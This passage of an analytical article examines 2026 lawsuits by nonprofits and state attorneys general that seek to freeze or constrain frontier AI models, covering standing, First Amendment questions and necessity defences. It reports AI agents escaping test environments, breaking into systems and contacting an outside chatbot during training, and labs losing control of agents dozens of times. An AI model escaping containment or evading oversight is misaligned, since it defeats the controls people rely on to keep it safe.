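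But an escape from a badly sealed test environment is mainly a reason to build a better test environment. To justify a freeze on all more capable models, the plaintiffs need to show that failures like this one will become much worse as models improve and that better safeguards won't keep up. They have to return to forecasts, including the leaders' own, to show that.

### Could a court grant the freeze?

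Bot Mutiny reported on 13 November that none of the defendants had filed a response and that it had found no ruling. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies didn't immediately reply to reporters. Their defences are fairly easy to guess. In September, before anyone had sued, lawyers answered "not so fast" when Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asked whether anybody could go to court before disaster strikes.

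To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it complains about. The nonprofit plaintiffs argue that they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' group that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Time spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

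This could work for Heat Initiative, if it can show that it moved staff off other child safety projects. It may be harder for the Alliance for Secure AI, because the companies will say that campaigning about AI is the group's normal work. Suing in state court probably helps all four, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that a group can't sue in federal court just because it spent money opposing what the defendant does.

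The companies will also call the harm speculative. An earlier lawsuit over a feared catastrophe failed partly for that reason. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that might swallow the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010, ruling that a speculative fear of future harm doesn't count as an injury.

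The leaders' words are most useful to the nonprofits here. The physicists at the collider said it was safe, while the heads of several AI companies have said in public that their technology might kill everyone. A judge can't easily dismiss the danger as the plaintiffs' fantasy when the defendants' leaders have warned of it too. But the companies can use the same quotations. Amodei gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well" and gave no date, so Anthropic can argue that its chief executive hasn't called a catastrophe likely or imminent.

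A judge who accepted that the danger was serious might still think that legislators or regulators should deal with it. California courts can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to decide complicated economic policy or do a regulator's job. Setting a limit on how capable AI may become and checking each new model against it seems much like regulatory work. The companies will also argue that California's legislators considered the dangers of frontier AI in 2025 and chose to require disclosure rather than impose a freeze.

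Something similar happened in *Juliana v. United States*, in which 21 young people sued the federal government over climate change. In 2020 an appeals court accepted much of their evidence about the danger but held that the remedy they wanted had to come from politicians. The nonprofits can answer that objection better because they are suing private companies under a law that lets judges order businesses to stop unlawful practices, but the order they want is still unusually drastic. Hetzscholdt seems right that they have strong evidence of safety problems in AI but a much weaker case for a freeze.

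Federal law is a smaller obstacle for now. A federal statute can override state law, but Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but a president's order can't override a state law by itself, and the Unfair Competition Law applies to every kind of business. The obstacle could grow if the new Congress sets national rules and forbids states to add their own.

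### Using someone's words against them

The companies may object that a court would be punishing their leaders for speaking. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and warnings about public dangers are among the speech it protects most strongly. The main answer is *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993).

After discussing a film about racist violence with friends, Todd Mitchell asked them whether they felt "hyped up to move on some white people", then pointed out a white boy walking by. The group beat the boy so badly that he was in a coma for four days. Wisconsin law allowed a longer sentence because Mitchell had chosen his victim by race, and prosecutors used his words to prove that he had. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence, holding that the First Amendment doesn't stop a court from using what a person said as evidence of his motive or intent.

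By the same reasoning, a judge can use Amodei's 25% estimate as evidence that Anthropic knew of the danger, as long as she orders the company to stop because of what it builds, not because of what he said. California makes the same distinction in its special procedure for dismissing lawsuits that attack free speech. In *Park v. Board of Trustees* (2017), the state's Supreme Court held that the procedure applies only when the speech itself is the alleged wrong, not when it is merely evidence.

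Mitchell's lawyers had also warned that people would hide their opinions if prosecutors could use those opinions against them later. The court found this too far-fetched, since few people keep quiet about a prejudice in case they one day commit a crime. The worry is more realistic for AI companies, which employ lawyers to consider how public statements could be used in court, and whose leaders talk publicly about catastrophe every few months.

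A different free-speech defence is that building an AI model is a form of expression. In a separate case against Colorado's attorney general, xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls AI systems "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression". A court that accepted this defence would be very reluctant to ban models that nobody has built yet, because American judges almost never ban speech in advance. The argument is stronger for a chatbot that writes essays than for an agent that steals passwords. In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida refused at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

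### The attorneys general

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Unlike the nonprofits, they don't have trouble establishing their right to sue, because enforcing these laws is part of an attorney general's job.

| Who sued | When | Defendants | Main harm alleged | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits | 12 November 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI companies | Loss of control, cyberattacks, possible extinction | No more capable models and no AI-run AI research |
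| California | 16 November 2026 | OpenAI | Break-ins by AI agents, misleading promises of safety | Safer practices, repayment of profits, penalties |
| Florida | 1 June 2026 | OpenAI and Altman | Violence, suicide and addiction linked to ChatGPT, misleading promises of safety | An end to these practices and, since September, no new models without outside oversight |
| Eight other states | October 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT coaching people to harm themselves or others | Penalties, and no self-improving models unless OpenAI can align them with human values |

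California's suit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, covers some of the same ground as the nonprofits' suit but leaves out most of the talk of catastrophe. In it, Attorney General Rob Bonta complains that discussion of the Hugging Face attack has "evoked science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. He argues instead that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little supervision. He quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but his case doesn't depend on it.

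Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the time he sued, it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK. These incidents did not necessarily involve a successful attack. In one on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent got out during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If this account is accurate, it is better evidence for a court of how well OpenAI controls its models than any p(doom) estimate.

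The penalties might be trivial. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and it has sued two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

Florida's complaint puts OpenAI's value at over $850 billion. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, such as by the number of customers OpenAI misled. The order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a reasonable complaint about fairness, but as a legal defence it has the same weakness as the tugboat owners' argument in *The T.J. Hooper*, because a whole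 industry can be careless. The reply would also be a useful admission for the nonprofits, who have sued OpenAI's main rivals too.

Florida makes the most direct accusation of recklessness. In his *Complaint* (2026), Attorney General James Uthmeier accuses Altman personally of "reckless and willful conduct" and "utter disregard for the risk to human life", and alleges that Altman himself chose which ChatGPT features to put into production. But the deaths he means are from shootings that ChatGPT allegedly helped people commit and suicides it allegedly encouraged. A court could find Altman reckless about those risks without deciding whether he is reckless about extinction.

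Florida's case also depends on reassuring statements, which matter most because Uthmeier alleges deception. They include OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes an earlier suit in Hawaii that likewise tried to hold the company to safety standards it had publicly endorsed. If a leader warns that AI is dangerous and also promises that his product is safe, plaintiffs can cite the warning as evidence that he knew of the danger and the promise as evidence that he misled people about it.

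Florida went further in September, filing a motion to stop OpenAI from building new models unless outsiders supervised the work. The judge had not ruled by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models and wouldn't resume until they had more safeguards. Florida's motion may not have been the main reason for the pause, since another of OpenAI's agents had just escaped.

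The eight states ask for a ban on self-improving models, which goes well beyond the harm they describe. Their complaints concern chatbots that give dangerous medical advice or coach teenagers to hurt themselves, and the ban wouldn't obviously fix either problem. The request suggests that worry about recursive self-improvement has spread from AI researchers to state governments, but a judge may ask how the ban relates to the case.

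The companies also face legal trouble if they agree to slow down. Bot Mutiny mentions another lawsuit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google of making an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and the plaintiffs could presumably quote the leaders' calls to pace frontier AI development. This gives some support to leaders who say they need the government to impose a slowdown, but it doesn't excuse a company that could slow down on its own.

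### The Stop AI protesters

The leaders' words may also help people who break the law to try to stop the leaders. Members of the group Stop AI repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and prosecutors charged them. In November 2025, while the case was awaiting trial, an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Altman and served him with a subpoena to testify. The group said it had been trying to stop OpenAI from killing everyone, and that the trial would be the first in which a jury of ordinary people heard about the danger of extinction from AI.

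That reasoning fits the defence of necessity, which allows a person to break the law to prevent something worse. Someone who smashes a car window to rescue a baby on a hot day isn't guilty of vandalism. In California, the defendant must show that he acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative and didn't create a greater danger. He must also have reasonably believed that his act was necessary.

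Altman's statements would help protesters show that their belief in the danger was reasonable. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether he was joking at the Airbnb conference or whether his estimates are sound. If the head of the company says that its technology may end the world, a member of the public has some reason to take the danger seriously. The defence is much weaker on the other points. It is hard to see how blocking a door for an afternoon would prevent extinction, and protesters can instead lobby, vote or go to court, as the four nonprofits did.

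American courts have mostly rejected the necessity defence from political protesters. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court refused it to people who had disrupted a tax office to protest against American policy in El Salvador, because the law they broke wasn't itself the cause of the harm. Stop AI has a slightly better argument, since it obstructed the company it blamed. A jury that acquitted the protesters on this ground would be finding their fear reasonable, without deciding whether Altman shared it or whether OpenAI was acting recklessly.
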